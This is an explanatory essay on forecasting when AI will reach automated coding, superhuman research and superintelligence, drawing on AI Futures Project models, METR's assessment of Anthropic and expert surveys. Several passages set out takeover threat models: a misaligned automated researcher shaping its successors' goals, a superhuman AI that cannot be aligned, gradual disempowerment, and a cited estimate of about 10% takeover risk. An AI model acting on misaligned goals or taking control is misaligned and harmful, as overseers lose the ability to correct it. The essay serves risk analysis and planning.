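# Timelines to Artificial Superintelligence and Whether Policy and Safety Work Can Finish in Time

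## The milestones and the deadline

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are working towards it. Researchers are looking for ways to keep it under control, officials are drafting laws and treaties, and campaigners are trying to build public support for both. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of ability.

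Whether the safety work can finish in time depends on the time left until some AI milestone and on the duration of the work, meaning the calendar time from its start until it has an effect. Nobody knows either quantity well. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. How much time it needs is disputed. Replying to Amodei's follow-up essay, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that researchers are probably more than a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence (to give it the goals its developers intend). Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown.

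### Four milestones

Much of the older debate is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI roughly as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it from the valley, but on the slope the mist thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered it. The term was useful for planning from a distance, but it becomes less useful as AI gets closer to that level.

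Forecasters have responded by defining narrower targets. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, now mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts a sequence of milestones. The tests below come from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress. Each test concerns what the AI could do if it were dropped into the present day.

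| Milestone | In plain words | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | On 1% of the computing power, the AI directs research as well as a staff whose every member matched the best one; it also passes the coding test |
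| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can do 95% of US remote-work jobs, though not all at once |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Under the same conditions, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

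Coding is the first milestone because an AI that writes all the code can still choose bad experiments. The AI Futures Project calls the missing skill *research taste*, which means setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a much broader achievement than automated research, but the test covers only work that people can do remotely, so an AI could pass it without being able to do physical work such as plumbing. If the best tax lawyer is three steps above the median one on some scale of skill, a superintelligent tax lawyer would be six steps above the best.

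The Project acknowledges that the model translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. The model's dates for the two broader milestones are therefore less reliable than its dates for the Automated Coder.

### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

To improve an AI system, researchers think of an experiment, write the code, run it on scarce computing chips and learn from the results. *Recursive self-improvement* begins when AI systems do this work themselves and produce better AI systems, which then do the work better. The *takeoff* is the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence.

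A takeoff could be short or long, depending on the balance between opposing effects. Better AI researchers make each experiment more valuable, but good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments anyone can run. The ratio *b* measures this balance. It is the time that one doubling of research speed takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes six months and *b* is 0.7, the next takes 4.2 months, the one after that about 2.9, and the infinite series adds up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months. Real systems would hit some limit before then, but progress would look explosive. If *b* is 1.2, the doublings take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months and keep getting longer, so further progress depends more and more on adding chips.

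The forecast behind *AI 2027* used a *b* of roughly 0.7. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had raised its median to 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste, though *b* still fell below 1 in 38% of its simulations. So some simulated takeoffs took only a few months, while others stalled until more computing power arrived. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later added the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better method, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

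*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that recursive self-improvement has no fixed starting moment, though it still makes sense to ask when it has begun in earnest, with humans less and less involved. Something like an early phase may be under way. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

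### When it becomes too late

For many policy and safety projects, the deadline comes before superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz distinguishes several timelines that people tend to conflate, including the time until humans drop out of AI research, until an AI visibly takes over, and until the *point of no return*, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

The last of these is the one that matters for planning. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo defines it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly, and argues that it could come years before AI holds any political power. The date also depends on the project. A law works through companies that can obey it and officials who can enforce it, while a safety method works through the engineers who train a model, and these groups can lose their influence at different times.

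Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, Chinese spies could probably obtain the training method and possibly the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A US law limiting how capable a model companies may train would then no longer bind everyone able to build the system. On this view, such a law has to be in force before the first Superhuman AI Researcher exists, and a legislature that waits for superintelligence will be too late to solve the problem alone.

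A method for aligning AI has a similar deadline for a different reason. Once a company lets an automated researcher design its successors, any flaw in the researcher's goals can shape the successors' goals, and the human staff will understand less and less of the work they are supposed to check. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to miss this deadline on their present course. Having a method on paper would not be enough either. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still locked up, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers are about to build their own. There is no time left to convince the rivals of the danger, so the outcome is settled even if the takeover takes years.

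Public campaigns may have the earliest deadline, because AI could make them too hard to win even before there is an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo describes a world in which fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. People there wish they had built a movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker. In another example, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously.

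Influence might also decline gradually, without any decisive day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because levers such as voting and consumer choice weaken. In that case, late work loses only part of its value. Kokotajlo allows for this possibility, and Mowshowitz expects the loss to be gradual but still finds the point of no return a useful idea. That seems right for scheduling, as long as the date is understood as a judgement about when most of a project's influence will be gone. People who agree on when superintelligence will arrive can therefore still disagree by years about the deadline.

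Ord uses *transformative AI* as the deadline, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned, or that has doubled the rate of technological progress. He chose it because plans that produce results after that point are likely to face severe disruption. One commenter objected that people will argue for years over whether AI has met this definition. Ord replied that with a precise test, such as AI replacing 99% of remote jobs, a planner would need a second forecast to connect the test to the deadline for solving alignment, and might get stuck on the last 1% of jobs, which hardly matter. Precise milestones do make forecasts easier to check afterwards, but a planner who uses one still has to work out how far ahead of it the deadline falls.

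### Reading a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability across many dates. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. The *mode* is the most likely year. In AI forecasts the mode is usually earlier than the median, because a milestone cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed by decades, which gives the distribution a long right tail.

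Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which Ord discusses, had a median of 2030, but the middle 80% of the probability stretched from 2027 to some time after 2050. That is much wider than the year or so either side that someone who hears "2030" will probably imagine. The distribution peaked in 2028, yet gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord converts it into US presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

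The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the mode when the scenario came out, and the medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* documents how *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others mistakenly compared that old mode with newer figures of a different kind, including medians, and reported a large delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a slip of about two and a half years if a bare year means its midpoint. Measuring from the 2027 mode instead makes the slip about three and a half years.

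For someone with work to finish, the early end of a forecast can matter more than the middle. In August 2026, three forecasters at the Project agreed much more closely on how soon the Automated Coder might arrive than on how late. Their 10th percentiles all fell between January and June 2027. Their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070.

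An unconditional forecast accounts for everything that might happen, including a law, treaty or voluntary pause that slows development, while a conditional forecast excludes some of these possibilities. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August 2026 that the Project had been unclear about which kind it was publishing. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to make later forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, for instance without government intervention to slow it. The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is likewise conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown.

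Dates that assume AI development continues at full speed are earlier than the dates one should actually expect. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 at full speed, and puts the chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date at 25%. The unconditional chance is then 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. The full-speed figure is more useful to someone drafting a law to slow AI down, because it describes the world before the law exists. A researcher whose work does not affect the speed of AI is better served by the unconditional figure.

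### What counts as finished

A project lasts until it changes what happens, which is usually long after the people working on it feel they are done. Most work has to pass through four stages.

| Work | Evidence | Decision | Adoption | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Researchers collect and analyse the data | An official or a company accepts the conclusion | The conclusion enters a rule or a design | The rule or design prevents some harm |
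| Law or treaty | Findings persuade officials that they need to act | A legislature passes the law, or states ratify the treaty | Agencies write the detailed rules and hire inspectors | Companies train or release models differently |
| Safety method | Experiments show that the method works | A company accepts its cost | Engineers build it into the training of the most capable models | Those models behave more safely than they otherwise would |
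| Public campaign | Organisers learn which message moves people | Groups agree on a demand | Enough people join to put pressure on politicians | A government or company changes course |

The rows often depend on one another, and when they do, their durations add up. A successful campaign may only bring a legislature to the point of decision, and the time needed to adopt the law starts then. Books show how long the later stages can take. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, which includes planning it, winning a contract, writing it, waiting for the publisher and then waiting another year or more for readers to act on it.

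In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that comes near the beginning of this process. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing it, because such tools do not exist today. If the government agrees and the effort succeeds, governments and companies will still have to decide to use the tools, and developers in several countries will have to comply, before AI development slows.

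## Estimating arrival from measured AI progress

To turn a measured trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a quantity that grows as AI improves, measures its present value, estimates how long it takes to double, and decides what value would mark the milestone. If the doubling time stays constant, then:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Errors in the threshold have a fairly small effect, since a threshold that is wrong by a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time is more serious, because a doubling time that is 20% too short makes the whole estimated wait 20% too short.

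### The length of tasks AI can do

An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, cites Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model should therefore succeed at about half the tasks that take a person that long, though it may need only a few minutes for each. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is much shorter.

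METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3x a year. An early 2026 update, described in *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly 10x a year. In response, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their own estimates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

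A rough calculation shows where the method is weak. Suppose the best model in February 2026 had an 80% horizon of one hour, and that an AI becomes an Automated Coder when its 80% horizon reaches one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That requires 11 doublings, which take 44 months at four months each, so the milestone arrives around October 2029.

The one-year threshold is a guess. Kokotajlo had previously required three years, which would add about six months to the calculation, but lowered the figure because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. An AI might reliably finish year-long tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests but still be a poor substitute for engineers who must work out what is worth building.

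Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend bends upward, with each doubling taking less time than the last. One reason to expect this is that an AI with no weaknesses compared with human programmers could do a task of any length. Its horizon would be infinite, which steady exponential growth never reaches. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 11 doublings take 27 months instead of 44, and the milestone arrives about 17 months earlier, around May 2028. A bend this modest would be hard to see in a few data points.

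The record so far doesn't settle whether the trend changed slope once or keeps getting steeper. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that the models of early 2026 continued the fast trend that began in 2024, which looks more like a single change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar acceleration on three of four capability measures, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts at a task and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so longer horizons may not resolve the disagreement either.

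### How much AI speeds up coding

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. Its forecasters think they can estimate an Automated Coder's uplift better than its time horizon.

Their simple model assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the part of the speed that AI has added. Kokotajlo's medians were a present coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold of 20x:

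log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
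| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Threshold of 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The 32x threshold is the median from the full AI Futures Model, and using it changes the projected arrival date by less than four months. The present uplift affects the date much more, which is a problem because estimates of it vary widely.

The low estimates come from an experiment described in METR's February 2026 update on AI and developer productivity. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. In an earlier round, in early 2025, AI had made such developers 19% slower. In the later round, it cut task times by an estimated 18% for ten developers from the original study and by 4% for 47 new recruits, which corresponds to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR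 thinks these figures are too low, because many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

The high estimates come from surveys. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average coding uplift of 4x. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Staff may also be reporting gains in speed rather than gains in value. METR's own survey (2026) distinguishes the two, since people with a fast assistant take on extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, someone who produces five charts in the time one used to take may not learn five times as much.

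The surveys are more useful for estimating the doubling time. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues raised this estimate to 3.5 months because the model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above the company's long-term trend. Exaggeration by staff would inflate the measured growth rate only if they overstated the added speed by a larger proportion over time. Kokotajlo still chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

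In a third approach, the forecasters related the leading AI company's revenue to AI capability and guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. Revenue is easier to check than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers.

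Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from task length, uplift and revenue, which he found striking. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he also chose the parameters for all three estimates, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These methods all relied on public data and small surveys. METR examined one company, Anthropic, more closely from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

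METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

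When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4x. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In either case, a forecast for the whole industry should not simply adopt Anthropic's figure.

The measured pace also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased models rules out that reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, redraws the chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. If that fit is right, some of the measured doubling would be a one-time gain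 from a larger class of model.

The share of the acceleration that comes from AI is the most important number for forecasting and the hardest to check. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation.

A pseudonymous critic, nostalgebraist, proposes a more ordinary cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Nobody attributed that change to AI assistance, because coding agents were still too weak. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, perhaps because the company got the same benefit from reinforcement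 learning a year later.

A better training method would explain the public benchmark scores about as well as AI assistance does. But a better method raises the speed of progress once, whereas assistance from improving AI should keep raising it, so a few more quarters of data would help to distinguish them. METR has seen more evidence than the critic, but readers cannot judge how much that should count because Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% estimate.

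Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

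Public statements may have understated the pace. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

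### What a doubled pace requires

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a researcher at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

AI capability depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up to the total growth rate. If software had been contributing half of the growth and the contribution from computing power stays the same, software must improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. If software had been contributing two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2x to 3x.

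Finding better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. Speeding up discovery 2x to 3x through labour alone therefore takes 4x to 9x as much labour. The required increase in labour rises over time because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that it is now 10x, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day.

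Anthropic staff informally report about 12x. Cotra finds the match with the calculated 10x surprisingly good, but it is weak confirmation because the self-reports have all the problems of the earlier surveys and the 10x depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If labour matters more than experiments do, a smaller uplift would be enough. The calculation shows why a 2x speedup of staff and a 2x speedup of AI progress are very different claims, which are easily confused in newspaper summaries.

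### The November forecasts

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a new forecast based largely on METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI assistance alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the fastest of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates the Project often uses, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

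They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
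| Apply a simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match a 1.7x speedup now | February 2027 |

The straight-line estimate for research taste is the most informative for a sceptic. It assumes that the current pace continues without further acceleration from AI. It holds up fairly well even if nostalgebraist is right about what caused the recent acceleration, because a doubled pace brings the milestone closer whatever the cause. It still assumes that Anthropic's recent rate is real and that benchmark scores are a good guide to research taste.

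The February 2027 estimate is less secure. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations, each with different values for unknown quantities such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026, and took the median date from those. This speedup was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining simulations come from an extreme part of its range and may match the present for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required a speedup of only 1.2x in May 2026, the estimated dates moved later.

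Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model and reached no firm conclusion. Such a large surprise is evidence that progress is faster, but also that the model doesn't describe AI research very well.

Most of the six methods rely on information from Anthropic, either through METR or the company's own publications, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. If Anthropic's index overstates progress, or its staff misjudge how much work AI is doing, several of the estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

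After considering all this, every forecaster in the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had been the most aggressive, with a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. A single assessment of one company had moved the group's forecasts earlier by a year or more.

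### OpenAI's pretraining record

Later in November, evidence of acceleration came from a second company. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are on text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

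OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The models' loss, expressed as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Pretraining loss doesn't show that AI progress is now seven times as fast, because it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later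 stages of training, so the earlier baseline trend in loss was unusually flat.

OpenAI may also have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026), another series of posts on LessWrong, argues that the company failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms, and the line bends at almost exactly that time. If this is right, the rapid improvement should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Others doubt the measurement itself, because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units.

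OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its trend, while broader indices of capability have not. METR hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Until someone tests this, the loss record supports the view that pretraining has improved quickly, but is much weaker evidence of how fast AI as a whole is progressing.

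The loss record can't produce a date by itself either, because nobody knows what loss an Automated Coder would have. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But that forecast still has to be connected to the work the finished model can do. Pachocki expects that AI could help bring a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, but this is an expert's judgement and doesn't follow from the loss curve alone.

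### From faster research to superintelligence

All the dates so far are based on the assumption that nothing slows the trend. A shortage of computing power is the most obvious thing that could. In Cotra's square-root model, enough extra labour can always compensate for a shortage of chips, so research never hits a ceiling. This may not hold for real research. If a team needs the result of one large experiment before it can design the next, a thousand more automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results.

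*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding deserves some weight because METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and the finding covers only one year. A chip shortage that hardly matters when researchers work ten times as fast could matter a great deal when they work a hundred times as fast.

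Data could be another limit. The AI Futures Model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. In the August update, Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a little, especially if companies cannot rely on AI-generated data. The public evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, which gives an AI far fewer chances to learn.

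No measured trend covers the last step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software keeps speeding up software research without additional chips, which means that *b*, the ratio between successive doubling times, stays below 1. Cotra also raises the possibility of superintelligence within a year, based on what she calls a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration keeps compounding.

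The forecasters fill this gap with judgement. In August, Halstead gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI last at least six months, and also capped the step's length in many simulations to allow for AI speeding up chip design. Lifland shortened the model's takeoff to account for automation in chip production and the wider economy. Because none of these adjustments comes from a measurement, a planner can put more trust in the estimates for automated research, uncertain as they are, than in any date for superintelligence derived from them.

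## Weighing expert forecasts and their track records

Measured trends end well short of superintelligence, so any date for it depends partly on judgement. Informed people disagree about that date by more than twenty years. Most of them have also underestimated AI recently, which is a reason to move their forecasts earlier, though it is hard to know by how much.

### An expert panel's median of 2050

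The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting world events, and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

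The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the main results. The Institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, and in which year this will happen if it does. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two tests:

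- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

| Group | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives | Median year for eight-hour software tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 2050 | 2030 |
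| Superforecasters | 80% | 2047 | 2028 |
| Public | – | – | 2037 |

The Institute's summary doesn't give the public's forecast date for AGI, but the public predicted much slower progress than the other groups on the narrower software question. The experts' median forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The experts gave all of these years on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, their figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and about 20% by 2039. Interpolating between the quartiles puts the chance at 50% around 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers, but they show that "experts say 2050" makes the panel sound more confident of AGI than it is.

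The panel's AGI has to beat only a professional in the top tenth, which makes it an easier target than Top-Expert-Dominating AI. But it is harder in other ways, because a company has to sell the system at an acceptable price and most of the panel has to agree that it exists, which might take years. These differences could explain a few years of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, but they could hardly explain twenty.

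The software question shows how quickly the panel's forecasts can become outdated. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. Even at METR's original doubling time of seven months, that would happen in early 2027, about three years before the experts' median forecast.

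Panellists have changed their forecasts slowly. Experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, covered health, economic growth and life satisfaction and produced no new AGI date. The 2050 figure therefore predates both METR's assessment of Anthropic and a burst of AI results in mathematics in the autumn.

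### How wording moves the answer

Small changes to a question can move the median forecast by decades. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Some researchers may have been thinking of jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep even if a machine could do them. Others may not have thought carefully about the question.

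The way an institute reports forecasts can also mislead readers. In an earlier LEAP wave, panellists read three scenarios for 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The Institute first presented these shares as probabilities, a mistake discussed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and later corrected its report. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks everyone will recognise it if it happens. The panellist's best guess for the share is then zero, because rapid progress probably won't happen, but a reader who mistook that share for a probability would conclude that the panellist thought it impossible. In Wave 8, panellists answer the AGI question with a probability, which avoids this problem, but it is still the probability that a panel will agree on something.

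### Informed views in late 2026

Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a severe risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. He put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed without precautions. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he was speaking as a private citizen. He cited METR's findings and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

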